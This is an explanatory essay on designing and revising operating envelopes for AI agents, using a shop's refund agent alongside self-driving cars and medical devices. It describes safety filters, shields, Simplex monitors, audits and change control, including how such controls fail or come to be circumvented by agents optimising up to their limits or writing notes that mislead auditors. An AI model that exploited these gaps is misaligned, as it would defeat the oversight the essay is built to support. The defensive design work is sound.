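| The day's refunds reach $10,000 | Stop paying | The payment system can do this without the agent |
| A customer reports a sparking kettle | Tell the customer to unplug it, then hand over | The customer may be in danger, and the agent's rules conflict |
| A faulty product feed affects 1,000 cases | Stop | Staff could not answer 1,000 questions in time |

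The shop also has to decide what happens when a fallback fails. If nobody answers a question by the next day, the agent can hand the case to a manager. If no manager is on duty, it can only stop. Stopping is the only fallback that doesn't need a person, so every chain of fallbacks has to end with it unless the system is allowed to carry on alone. The shop can make sure that stopping is safe before switching the agent on. Waymo could not do that for every junction in San Francisco, where the safety of a stopped car depended on whether an ambulance was behind it.

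## Setting limits that leave time to recover

A fallback helps only if the system starts it early enough. Suppose a car is heading for the edge of a quarry at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can take off 5 metres per second every second, and a rule requires it to stay at least 30 metres from the edge. To stop, the car needs

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

so at 35 metres it is obeying the rule and will go over the edge anyway, at about 7 metres per second with the brakes fully on. At 10 metres per second the same car needs only 10 metres, and the rule holds it back for no good reason. No fixed distance suits both speeds. A good limit has to depend on where the system is heading as well as where it is.

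### States from which recovery is possible

A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, the system has at least one action that keeps it in the set. The same is true of the next state, so the system can stay in the set for as long as it runs. If every state in the set is safe, the system can also stay safe for that long.

The car's state is its distance from the edge, d, and its speed, v. The safe set contains every state in which the car has not gone over the edge. The largest control-invariant set inside it contains only the states with d ≥ v²/(2a), which excludes being 35 metres away at 20 metres per second. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives the extreme example of a vehicle that is just touching a wall and moving towards it at the speed of light. The vehicle hasn't yet broken a rule against passing through the wall, but no brakes could stop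 it from doing so.

Engineers can compute the largest control-invariant set for simple systems, but usually not for complicated ones. For those, they look for a smaller set built around a recovery action they understand, such as braking hard in a straight line. Using the smaller set makes the limit stricter than it needs to be.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, turns the control-invariant set into a number that a program can check. It is zero or more inside the set and negative outside. For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/(2a), which is how much room would be left after a full stop. For a system that acts in steps, *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition as

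h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

so the spare distance may shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step. If it starts at h₀, it is still at least (1 − γ)ᵏ · h₀ after *k* steps, which is never negative.

The check runs as a filter between the main controller and the brakes:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the next state.
3. If the condition holds, the action goes ahead unchanged.
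4. If not, the filter substitutes the closest action that meets the condition.

Suppose the filter runs ten times a second with γ = 0.1, and the car is 60 metres from the edge at 20 metres per second. It has 20 metres to spare. Keeping its speed for one step reduces that to 18, which the condition just allows. In the next step the spare distance may fall only to 16.2 metres. Keeping the same speed would reduce it to 16, so the filter makes the car brake gently, at about 0.5 metres per second squared, and then harder over the next few seconds. Full braking leaves the spare distance unchanged, so it always meets the condition. With γ = 1, the car could keep its speed until it had almost nothing to spare and would then have to brake with full force.

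Kim tested such filters on a simulated robot that had to cross a 10-metre square containing ten obstacles. The robot could change its speed by at most 5 metres per second every second. A simple rule that looked for collisions only 0.02 seconds ahead failed in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the robot's top speed. The rule took effect too late because, even at 1 metre per second, the robot needs 10 centimetres to stop but travels only 2 centimetres in 0.02 seconds. With a barrier filter on either of its two most cautious settings, the robot had no collisions in 100 trials at each of the five top speeds.

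On more aggressive settings, the same filter let the robot collide in up to 82% of trials. These settings allow a fast approach, so the robot may need to brake harder than it can. A function is a valid barrier only if there is always an action that satisfies the condition, and Kim complains that researchers often assume this without checking. The absence of collisions on the cautious settings doesn't prove that such an action always exists.

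In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the barrier for a simulated racing car. They labelled a state safe only if at least one emergency manoeuvre, simulated within the car's steering and braking limits, would avoid a crash. On 200 new layouts, the planner had 12 unsafe runs without the filter and none with it, and it succeeded equally often either way.

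### Shielding

A barrier filter works well for quantities such as speed, which it can adjust slightly. An agent that chooses from a list of actions needs something else, because there may be no such thing as a slightly smaller cancellation. A shield is a component that checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to build one:

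1. Write a model of the situations the agent can be in, its actions, and where each action may lead.
2. For every action in every situation, compute the risk of eventually reaching a disaster.
3. Forbid the actions whose risk is above a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%.
4. Let the agent choose freely among the rest.

The second step lets the shield look ahead. Suppose the refund agent tries to cancel an order while the payment system is down. The cancellation does no harm by itself, but it would leave the customer with neither the goods nor the money. A shield that models both the cancellation and the refund would block the cancellation.

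*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both keep the overall chance of disaster within a chosen limit and never interfere with an agent that is already safe enough. Suppose the limit is 5%, and each run passes through either situation A or situation B, with equal probability. One agent takes a 10% risk in A and none in B, and another does the reverse, so both have an overall risk of 5%. A shield that never interferes with either agent has to allow both gambles. A third agent can then gamble in both situations, for an overall risk of 10%. The designer has to choose between blocking some acceptable behaviour and accepting a weaker guarantee.

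Kim also tested a filter, built from barrier functions, that corrects an agent's actions as it runs. A simulated robot that had learned to move through a crowd of 20 moving obstacles collided in 19.4% of 500 runs. Penalising risky moves during training reduced the rate to 15.6%. Correcting unsafe moves at run time, without changing the training, reduced it to 10.8%, and doing both reduced it to 9.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions partly to the fact that avoiding one obstacle can conflict with avoiding another, in which case no available move satisfies every condition.

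An agent can also come to depend on its filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained only with a filter performed well with it and much worse without it. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to keep training with the filter on and penalise the agent each time the filter intervenes. Afterwards the filter changed 6.1% of the vehicles' actions, down from 13.7%. The share of actions that a filter changes is worth monitoring with or without this training. If the payment system starts rejecting 14% of the refund agent's requests instead of 6%, something has changed, even though no bad payment has gone out.

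### The Simplex design

A Simplex system takes control away from the agent instead of correcting its individual actions. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. For the refund agent, this controller could be a short program that refunds parcels the courier has confirmed as lost and queues every other case.

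Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system around a pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm. A neural network normally did the balancing, and the simple controller was a standard linear formula. The researchers first estimated the region from which the simple controller could recover. The monitor then computed an index from the pendulum's angles and speeds, scaled so that any value below 1 was inside that region:

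1. While the index is below 1, the neural network stays in control.
2. When the index reaches 1, or the network's answer is late, the simple controller takes over.
3. The network gets control back only when the index has fallen below 0.1.

The gap between 1 and 0.1 keeps the system from constantly switching back and forth. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. In 10,000 samples, the slowest exchange with the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds, barely meeting its deadline. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The simple controller took over and steadied it, and then the network resumed. This demonstrates that the switch works, but the researchers don't give a failure rate for the pendulum.

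The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum from inside the region to somewhere beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this gap and write that a monitor should use a prediction of the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimated region was well inside the true one, so they relied on that margin instead.

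### Margins in constrained learning

All three mechanisms act while the agent runs. Designers can also train the agent to keep a margin from its limits, which matters because the best permitted policy often uses up its cost limit.

The simplest method is to train against a tighter limit than the real one. If the shop thinks fast handling could become up to 25% more error-prone, it should train the refund agent to a limit of 20/1.25 = 16 wrong refunds per 1,000 cases. The agent's score falls from 14 to 13.2. The method is easy to explain and audit, but somebody has to guess the 25%.

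Another approach is to start the penalty before the agent reaches the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, subtract a penalty from the agent's objective that is, for most of the range inside the limit,

−(1/τ) · log(d − J_c)

where d is the limit, J_c is the agent's expected cost and τ is a setting. Each time the remaining room halves, the penalty for using up a little more of it doubles. For the refund agent, an extra wrong refund per 1,000 cases comes with 0.2 points of score. With τ = 1, the penalty outweighs that gain once the room shrinks to 5, so the agent settles at 15 wrong refunds and a score of 13. With τ = 5 it settles at 19 and scores 13.8. A fixed price per wrong refund offers no such stable point.

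Yang and colleagues tested their method, PCPO, on four simulated robots with speed limits. On every robot, it averaged 4% to 6% below the limit. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, with a limit of 450, PCPO averaged 432 ± 16, compared with 515 ± 294 for a method that raises its penalty only after a violation. PCPO also earned more reward, 3,747 against 3,303. Staying below the limit can't earn more reward than the best policy the limit permits, so the other method probably lost more reward by swinging across the limit than PCPO lost by keeping a margin. PCPO also gives the agent an extra reward for exploring carefully near the limit, so its penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

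Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe IP3O, which gives the agent a small bonus for staying inside the limit and smoothly turns that bonus into a penalty as the agent crosses the limit. The bonus levels off deep inside the limit because otherwise an agent could do best by being extremely cautious and never finishing its task. On two simulated robots, setting α, which controls the size of the bonus, to 0.5 kept the agents within the limit. An α of 0.1 earned more reward but led to frequent violations, and values above 0.5 improved compliance little further. On another set of tasks, IP3O complied with the limits better than the methods it was compared with but earned slightly less reward.

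Robust methods derive the margin from a list of things that could go wrong. The designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible environments, and the agent must satisfy

max over P in 𝒫 of J_c(π, P) ≤ d

which means that its expected cost has to stay within the limit even in the worst of them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, trained agents on a grid where a short path ran close to hazards and a longer one avoided them. The ordinary agent learned the short path, which was fine until the ground became slippery. The robust agent learned the longer one.

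In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this kind of protection. They trained agents to withstand an attacker that gradually corrupts their observations, and compared them with agents that had no robust training.

| Task | Reward given up when nothing goes wrong | Cost under attack, ordinary agent | Cost under attack, robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 17% | 75.4 | 3.8 |
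| Ball-Run | 9% | 241.5 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 8% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 7% | 30.8 | 0.2 |

On three of the tasks, giving up 7% to 17% of the reward prevented nearly all the harm. On Car-Circle, giving up 8% prevented almost none, because the ordinary agent was hardly vulnerable. Under attack, the robust agents also earned more reward than the ordinary ones, so whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how often something goes wrong. The protection is also partly specific to the threat. Against a different attacker, the robust agent's cost on Ball-Circle was 15.6, and an agent trained against that attacker did better, at 8.6.

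### A dashboard that runs half an hour late

Software has no momentum, so its limits may not always need a braking distance. In Kim's simulations, even the simple look-ahead rule produced no collisions when the robot could stop the instant it received the order. Likewise, the $10,000 limit needs no margin if the payment system checks the day's running total before each refund.

The momentum comes back when something continues after the limit has been reached. Suppose the running total is not connected to the payment system, and staff enforce the limit by watching a dashboard that is 30 minutes behind. A faulty product feed makes the agent pay out $2,000 a minute. It reaches $10,000 after five minutes, but the dashboard doesn't show this until minute 35. By then the agent has paid another $60,000. In general,

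total paid = trigger + (maximum rate × delay)

where the trigger is the figure on the dashboard at which staff stop the agent.

| Trigger | Maximum rate | Total paid by the time the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,000 a minute | $70,000 |
| $4,000 | $2,000 a minute | $64,000 |
| $10,000 | $200 a minute | $16,000 |
| $4,000 | $200 a minute | $10,000 |

An earlier trigger alone can't solve the problem, because the agent can pay six times its daily limit during the delay. The rate cap prevents most of the overspending, and the payment system can enforce it without knowing the day's total. The delay has to include all the time before payments stop. If someone takes ten minutes to react to the dashboard, the agent can pay another $2,000 even with the cap.

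If the shop usually refunds close to $10,000 over ten hours, or about $17 a minute, the $4,000 trigger would lead staff to stop a healthy agent after about four and a half hours on an ordinary day. A lower cap or a shorter delay allows a higher trigger. With a cap of $50 a minute, which is still three times the usual pace, the trigger can be $8,500. With figures only five minutes old and a cap of $200 a minute, it can be $9,000.

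Some systems act too fast for a person to notice a problem and intervene in time. Knight Capital built up unwanted positions at an average of about $148 million a minute, so even a one-minute delay would have been costly.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) treats how fast a system acts and its authority to commit resources as separate dimensions of autonomy. It argues that autonomy should expand only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance, and a named person responsible for escalation. For the shop, these could be the dashboard total, an order to stop payments, and the duty manager. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test this rule. But if no action has been chosen in advance, the time staff spend deciding what to do adds to the delay.

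### Actions that the shop can undo

Reversible actions give the shop another way to recover. Suppose the payment system holds each refund for 30 minutes before sending the money. When the dashboard reaches $10,000 at minute 35, staff can still cancel every refund the agent has requested since minute 5. The shop loses $10,000 instead of $70,000, even without an early trigger or a rate cap, though customers wait an extra half hour for their money. The hold has to last at least as long as it takes to notice the problem and respond. Railway similarly holds deleted volumes for 48 hours.

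Many actions can be undone only for a while. The shop can cancel a store credit until the customer spends it. It can recall a parcel until the courier delivers it, but it can't recall an email that someone has read. An envelope should therefore specify how long an action stays reversible and who can reverse it.

Irreversible actions need a separate budget. If one daily limit covers everything, the agent can use all of it on payments that the shop can't get back. The shop might let the agent commit $10,000 a day in total, but send no more than $3,000 of that without a hold. For deleting customer records, the budget could be zero, so every deletion needs approval. Someone has to decide which budget each tool's actions count against.

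Changes to the agent should also be introduced in stages. Suppose an updated agent gets 10% of its decisions wrong, handles 1,000 cases a day, and is audited with a two-day delay. If the new version handles every case from the start, it makes 200 wrong decisions before anyone knows. If it handles only 5% of cases, it makes 10. But a small fault can go unnoticed in a small stage. If the update doubled wrong refunds from 20 to 40 per 1,000 cases, the 100 cases the new version handles in two days would contain about four wrong refunds instead of two, a difference the shop couldn't distinguish from chance.

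A system can also check proposed changes before they take effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts shields and Simplex to agents that manage cloud infrastructure by requiring each change to pass a gate. Software can reliably enforce the gate, but the judgement about whether a change makes sense is still probabilistic, so the system still needs a way to undo changes.

### What the guarantees assume

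The proofs behind these mechanisms depend on a usable model of what each action will do. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only half their usual force, the car needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40, and a filter that assumes dry tarmac will start braking much too late. Vamsi and colleagues found that a barrier filter designed for a simplified vehicle model was unsafe in 29% to 35% of runs. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-legged robot had to cross a slanted, slippery ramp. A filter that ignored disturbances consistently let it slide out of the safe area, while one that used data from 5,000 earlier steps on the course kept it safe in four runs out of five. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for errors in a learned model by blocking every action that would be unsafe in at least one version of the environment that fits the data.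 This restricts the agent heavily until it has collected a lot of data.

The system also needs a correct estimate of its own state. If the speedometer shows 18 metres per second when the car is doing 20, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 32.4 metres. A car that starts braking that far from the edge reaches it at almost 9 metres per second. The Cruise car's fallback failed in this way because the car had misclassified the collision. Extra margin can cover small errors like the speedometer's, but no reasonable margin can make up for failing to identify a pedestrian.

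Finally, these limits depend on someone describing the safe set correctly. A barrier function based only on distance to the quarry won't prevent a collision with a cyclist on the road, and a cap on the rate of refunds won't limit vouchers.

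## Revising an envelope while the agent is running

Few organizations will describe the safe set correctly at first, and even a correct description may become wrong within months. It therefore makes sense to treat an operating envelope as a hypothesis that harm will stay below a stated level if the agent keeps to the limits and certain assumptions hold. The organization can check those assumptions while the agent runs and change the limits when one fails.

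### Assumptions, an owner and an expiry date

Nobody wrote down the assumptions behind the refund agent's $100 limit, so nobody reviewed the limit when outside sellers arrived. A short record of them, kept with the limit, would have prompted a review.

| Assumption behind the $100 limit | What the shop checks | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|
| A typical order costs about $40 | Median order value, every week | A median below $30 or above $50 |
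| Few claims are false | A random sample of claims | More than 10% false |
| The shop supplies all the goods | The list of sellers | The first outside seller |

The last check is the most useful of the three because it takes effect before the first bad refund. The record also needs an owner, a named person who can lower the limit without asking anyone.

An expiry date guards against changes that none of the checks would catch, but it can also lead the owner to renew the envelope without reviewing it. If the agent lost all its authority on the expiry date, staff would have to handle 1,000 cases a day, which is about 83 hours of work a day at five minutes per case. The owner would probably renew the envelope without reading it to avoid this. If the limit drops to $50 instead, the shop can tolerate the inconvenience of a missed review for a week or two.

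### Safety performance indicators

Makers of self-driving cars have a formal version of this record. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check the argument against what happens on the road.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that an indicator needs a measured quantity, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that fails if the quantity crosses the threshold. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses is only a measurement until engineers decide how many misses the other sensors can make up for. Some indicators make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres,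 a single incident may be the one it allowed for, so engineers need the fleet's record to tell whether there are too many.

Collisions are a lagging indicator because the harm has already happened, while unexpected activations of a fail-safe are a leading indicator. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. The paper also lists possible responses to a violation, including lowering speeds, excluding certain areas and grounding the fleet.

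They also point out that an indicator works in only one direction. A violation shows that the claim is false, but the claim can be false without any violation. They therefore propose indicators about the indicators. For the refund agent, three of these would be:

- an audit finds serious harm although no leading indicator had moved, so the shop is watching the wrong things;
- new alarms arrive before staff have finished with the last ones, so the team can't keep up;
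- the shop tightens a limit and the same alarm recurs, so the response didn't work.

Ratiu and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they say that the limitations of safety performance indicators are not well studied.

### Near-limit events and changes of version

Counts of near-limit events are easy to collect and give early warning that a limit may need revising. Suppose an agent can refund up to $100, and refunds of between $90 and $100 rise from 2% of all refunds to 9%. The agent may be paying as much as the limit allows, customers may have learned what it approves, or prices may have gone up. The count doesn't show which of these happened, but each is a reason to review the limit. A rise is more informative than a high level, because an optimising agent may work close to its limits even when nothing is wrong.

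When the shop knows something has changed, it shouldn't wait for the figures to move. Each morning, ordinary software can compare the agent's model version, its tools and the shop's product categories with the list the owner approved. If anything differs, the limit drops until someone reruns the tests. For example, a test of Waymo's August 2025 software release was the test most likely to expose the conflict between the company's school-bus rules.

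No version number marks a change in the market, but the shop can compare this week's claims with a stored sample. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) tested such a comparison on patient records from two hospitals. With batches of 500 or more patients, its drift score raised an alarm for every batch from the second hospital and for none from the first. With batches of 25, it ranked a second-hospital batch above a first-hospital one only 82% of the time. The score measures changes only in the inputs, so a similar score at the shop would miss the new rule on opened headphones.

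### What 300 random audits can show

The complaint rate stayed at 0.8% while harm rose from 1.6% of customers to 8%, so the shop needs some measure of harm that doesn't depend on customers speaking up. Suppose it picks 300 cases at random, finds out what each customer was owed, and discovers no harm at all. If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

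p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the shop can be 95% confident that the agent harms no more than about 1% of customers. That still allows ten harmed customers a day at 1,000 cases a day.

The same audit would find about 24 harmed customers, give or take five, at a harm rate of 8%, and about five at the original 1.6%. An audit of this size will hardly ever miss a fivefold rise in harm, but it can't reliably detect small differences. If the shop's ceiling is 2% and the true rate is 1.6%, the shop would need to audit about 7,000 cases to have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is under the ceiling.

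The shop can act before the whole sample is in. If it audits ten cases a day and investigates whenever a week's 70 audits find four or more harmed customers, it has an 82% chance of noticing an 8% harm rate in the first week. At a harm rate of 1.6%, this rule raises a false alarm in 2.6% of weeks, or once or twice a year.

The calculation assumes that every case is equally likely to be chosen, including refusals and cases the customer gave up on. A sample of refunds alone would miss people who were owed money and never got it. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise harm in the cases they review. If the agent's notes leave out what the customer said, an auditor who reads only the notes will agree with the agent. Small groups need their own samples, because 300 random cases will include only about three from a product line with 1% of sales.

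### Changes agreed in advance

Once an audit or an indicator has found a problem, someone has to change the agent or its limits, and that change can also go wrong. Medical regulators face this risk with software that improves as it collects data. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI medical device can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without a new submission.

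The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes that the provider defined in advance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. This matters because a plan that said only "we may retrain the model" would permit almost anything.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans, shows how a plan works in practice. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the first version when lung capacity is missing. The plan required proof that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared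 88.0% of patients without the disease, up from 86.6%. It passed the test, though the improvements could be due to chance. The developers did the study themselves, and the data were collected between 2005 and 2018, so the results are weaker evidence of how the update performs on today's patients.

Chemical plants use a broader procedure called management of change. In 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after the operators had bypassed a faulty reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. Since 1992, US plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals have had to write down, before making a change, its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt. A supplier's new language model should count as a change even if it plugs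 into the same software, because the specification covers only the connection and the shop using the model cares about its behaviour.

Self-driving car companies expand their operations in stages. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. Each stage limits how many people a fault can affect, but it tests the cars only in the conditions they happen to encounter. Waymo tested its cars on the state's freeways for years before carrying the public there, and the cars still drove into closed lanes in 2026.

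### Is there evidence that such plans work?

There is some evidence that companies can follow change control plans, but very little on whether the plans prevent harm. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a plan. The method was new that year, so uptake may have grown since. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that almost no devices, with or without a plan, had been tested to see whether patients did better.

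Gradual decline is also hard to see from outside. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's adverse event database can't record it, because a slow loss of accuracy doesn't count as an event. Each time new data arrive, their software decides separately whether to release the new version and whether the version already in use is still safe. In one test, contaminated training data reduced the share of sepsis cases the new version detected from 72.3% to 70.2%. That was above the minimum of 66%, but the software sent the version for clinical review because it was too far below the fixed reference. The researchers built this test to produce that decision, so it confirms the logic but doesn't show how often the system would catch real decline.

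Management of change and staged permits are older, but every plant or company in a jurisdiction has to follow the same rules, so there is no obvious comparison group. Accident investigators often find a change that nobody reviewed, but they seldom study the unreviewed changes that did no harm.

### A certificate for one version

Tuan and Sanyal propose a stricter rule for software agents. Their "Trust Certificate" contains the envelope, the test scenarios, the result of each test, a verdict and a date. A digital signature ties the certificate to specific versions of the agent's code, its language model, and the formal description of industry rules that the tests are based on. A change to any of the three voids the certificate, which also expires after a fixed time.

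An agent that passes at least 95% of its tests can go into service. Between 80% and 95%, a person with the right authority has to decide, and below 80% the infrastructure blocks the agent. The block is enforced outside the agent's software, so that software can't bypass it.

Binding the certificate to a version stops a shop from relying on last year's tests of a different model. It also stops people from passing off an upgrade as routine maintenance. But an urgent repair voids the certificate just as a risky new feature does, so a shop might put off small fixes to avoid retesting. A predetermined change plan could cover those fixes. If the customers change but the agent doesn't, the certificate stays valid until it expires.

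For now, a shop could rely on this kind of certificate to identify which version somebody tested, but would learn much less from it about whether that version is safe. The proposal requires tests that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but the best method in the pilot covered only about half. When the researchers planted faults in agents, tests from that method caught 40% of the faults, compared with 48% to 57% for three simpler methods, although the differences were not statistically reliable. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal call the pass marks illustrative, and nobody has yet compared them with how often certified agents fail in service. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

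### Won't an adjustable envelope just get wider?

The advantage of a fixed limit over everything described so far is that nobody can argue for raising it. The benefits of a wider envelope are immediate and easy to count, while the harm is delayed and uncertain. The organisations Rasmussen described and the shuttle programme both drifted towards danger in this way. If the shop raises its refund limit by 10% every quarter, each increase looks modest, but the limit more than doubles to $214 in two years. The claimed uses of medical devices can also widen without any formal change. Almarie and colleagues cite a review which found that makers of nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market described capabilities beyond the uses the FDA had cleared.

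Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulation, a manufacturer keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic test. Each update lowers one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 percentage points and raises the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one falls. The approval rule tolerates a loss of up to 5 points, so every update looks acceptable next to the one before it. But each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points. After ten updates both are down by 6.25 points, more than the rule would have allowed in one step. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

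Creep happened consistently when the rule compared each update only with the last approved version. Comparing updates only with the first version wasn't enough either. In a second simulation, the product improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. That rule let it deteriorate because even a much worse version still beat the original. Requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version kept creep under control.

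So the objection holds for a shop that judges each new limit against the current one, but it is much weaker for a shop that goes back to the original evidence each time. The error-control guarantees in this work, however, depend on a stable population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that they fail when the data change over time, which is when a shop most needs to revise its limits.

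### Unequal rules for narrowing and widening

Another protection is to make the envelope easy to narrow and hard to widen. Narrowing can be automatic, but widening should require fresh evidence from the new conditions and approval from someone other than the people who run the agent and benefit when it does more.

US drug law already works roughly like this. A drug maker may strengthen a warning on a label before the FDA approves the new wording if it has new information and enough evidence that the drug causes the problem (Federal Register, 2008). But if it makes a major change to how it manufactures the drug, it needs approval before distributing the product (eCFR).

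Software can often tell whether a revision narrows or widens an envelope, as Progent does. Armesto and Kolb prove that if every condition in a delegation envelope becomes stricter and the list of available actions stays the same, the new envelope permits nothing that the old one didn't. The proof doesn't cover adding tools or roles, or splitting one action into several, so those changes need review even if each looks like an improvement.

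Changes to the measurements should count as widening too. A manager who halves the number of audits, or redefines a "wrong refund", leaves the $100 limit in place but makes it easier to exceed the others unnoticed. The US nuclear rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a plant operator make many changes without approval, but not those that raise the risk of an accident "more than a minimal" amount, make a new type of accident possible, or depart from the approved method of evaluating safety. The last condition covers changes to measurement. The operator must also keep a written justification for each change and report to the regulator at least every two years.

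The operator decides whether a change needs outside review. At US nuclear plants, the plant's own staff do this screening, according to NRC OIG, the nuclear regulator's inspector general. Southern California Edison relied largely on this rule when it installed redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of other tubes, and the plant never restarted. The company had judged the redesign for itself, though an outside review might also have missed the design error. For automated vehicles, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* has a regulator develop the safety thresholds, with the manufacturer consulted and the operator only informed of the result.

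### The cost of a one-way ratchet

Outside approval is slow. The median AI device in Almarie and colleagues' sample spent 162 days under FDA review, and the slowest took 887. When US nuclear regulators proposed requiring licence amendments for certain changes, a critic told the NRC that the procedure could be "unduly time consuming" without making anyone safer. A shop can move faster, but a delay still takes up staff time. If 30 customers a day are owed between $100 and $150, and staff spend five minutes on each, a two-week wait for a higher limit takes up 35 hours.

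False alarms do more harm when narrowing the envelope takes a moment and restoring it takes weeks. The weekly audit rule produces about 1.4 false alarms a year. If the shop had ten such triggers and needed two weeks to recover from each alarm, it would spend up to 28 weeks a year with a needlessly narrowed envelope. A dishonest competitor could make this worse by filing fake complaints. The shop can avoid most of this lost time by letting the reviewer restore the old envelope the same day if the investigation finds that the alarm was false. If the alarm was real and the shop has since fixed the fault, going back to the old limits counts as widening and needs new evidence.

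Narrowing an envelope isn't always safe, either. Armesto and Kolb's result covers which actions an envelope permits, not how much harm follows. An agent that loses permission to issue refunds may have just cancelled an order that it now can't refund, and a car that loses permission to drive on a freeway still has to get off it. The automatic step should therefore switch the agent to a smaller envelope that the shop has already tested.

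A small shop may also have nobody independent to ask. Whoever keeps the accounts is probably the best available reviewer, provided her pay doesn't depend on how many cases the agent closes. She needs to see the audit results as well as the request. Yan's volunteers often approved overreach when asked, which suggests that a second signature alone offers little protection.

### The refund agent's envelope, rewritten

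The original envelope had six lines. The new version changes each of them and adds a seventh.

| Original line | New line | Failure it addresses | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from one home market | Orders delivered to and paid for from the home market, for goods the shop supplies, under the current returns policy | Changed conditions: forwarded parcels, outside sellers, outdated rules | New kinds of fraud that look like ordinary claims |
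| Up to $100 per order | Up to $100 of value per order in any form, counting vouchers, exchanges and replacements | Specification gap: the $300 voucher, the refund on top of a replacement | Favours that are hard to price; a $110 refund still has to wait for staff |
| Up to $10,000 a day | The same total, enforced by the payment system, with a rate cap and at most $3,000 a day sent without a 30-minute hold | Limits that bind nothing, or take effect too late | Steady losses below the daily total |
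| At most 20 wrong refunds per 1,000 cases | The same limit, but developers tune the agent to 16, and random audits supply the figure | Optimisation up to the limit; versions that pass by luck | Small overruns: 300 audits can't distinguish 16 from 20 |
| Complaints in under 1% of cases | Complaints prompt an investigation but never justify a wider limit; random audits must keep estimated harm under 2% | Measure drift | Rare but severe harm, and harm that auditors can't recognise |
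| The agent hands over to a person | The agent asks, stops or hands over, depending on the edge; silence means no, and payments stop if the queue gets too long | Fallbacks that depend on someone being free | Staff who approve without looking |
| (None) | A named owner, recorded assumptions and a 90-day expiry; a new model, tool or product line lowers the limits until someone has retested the agent; only the accounts manager can widen them | Limits that outlast their reasons; outward drift | Changes that nobody notices, and pressure on the accounts manager |

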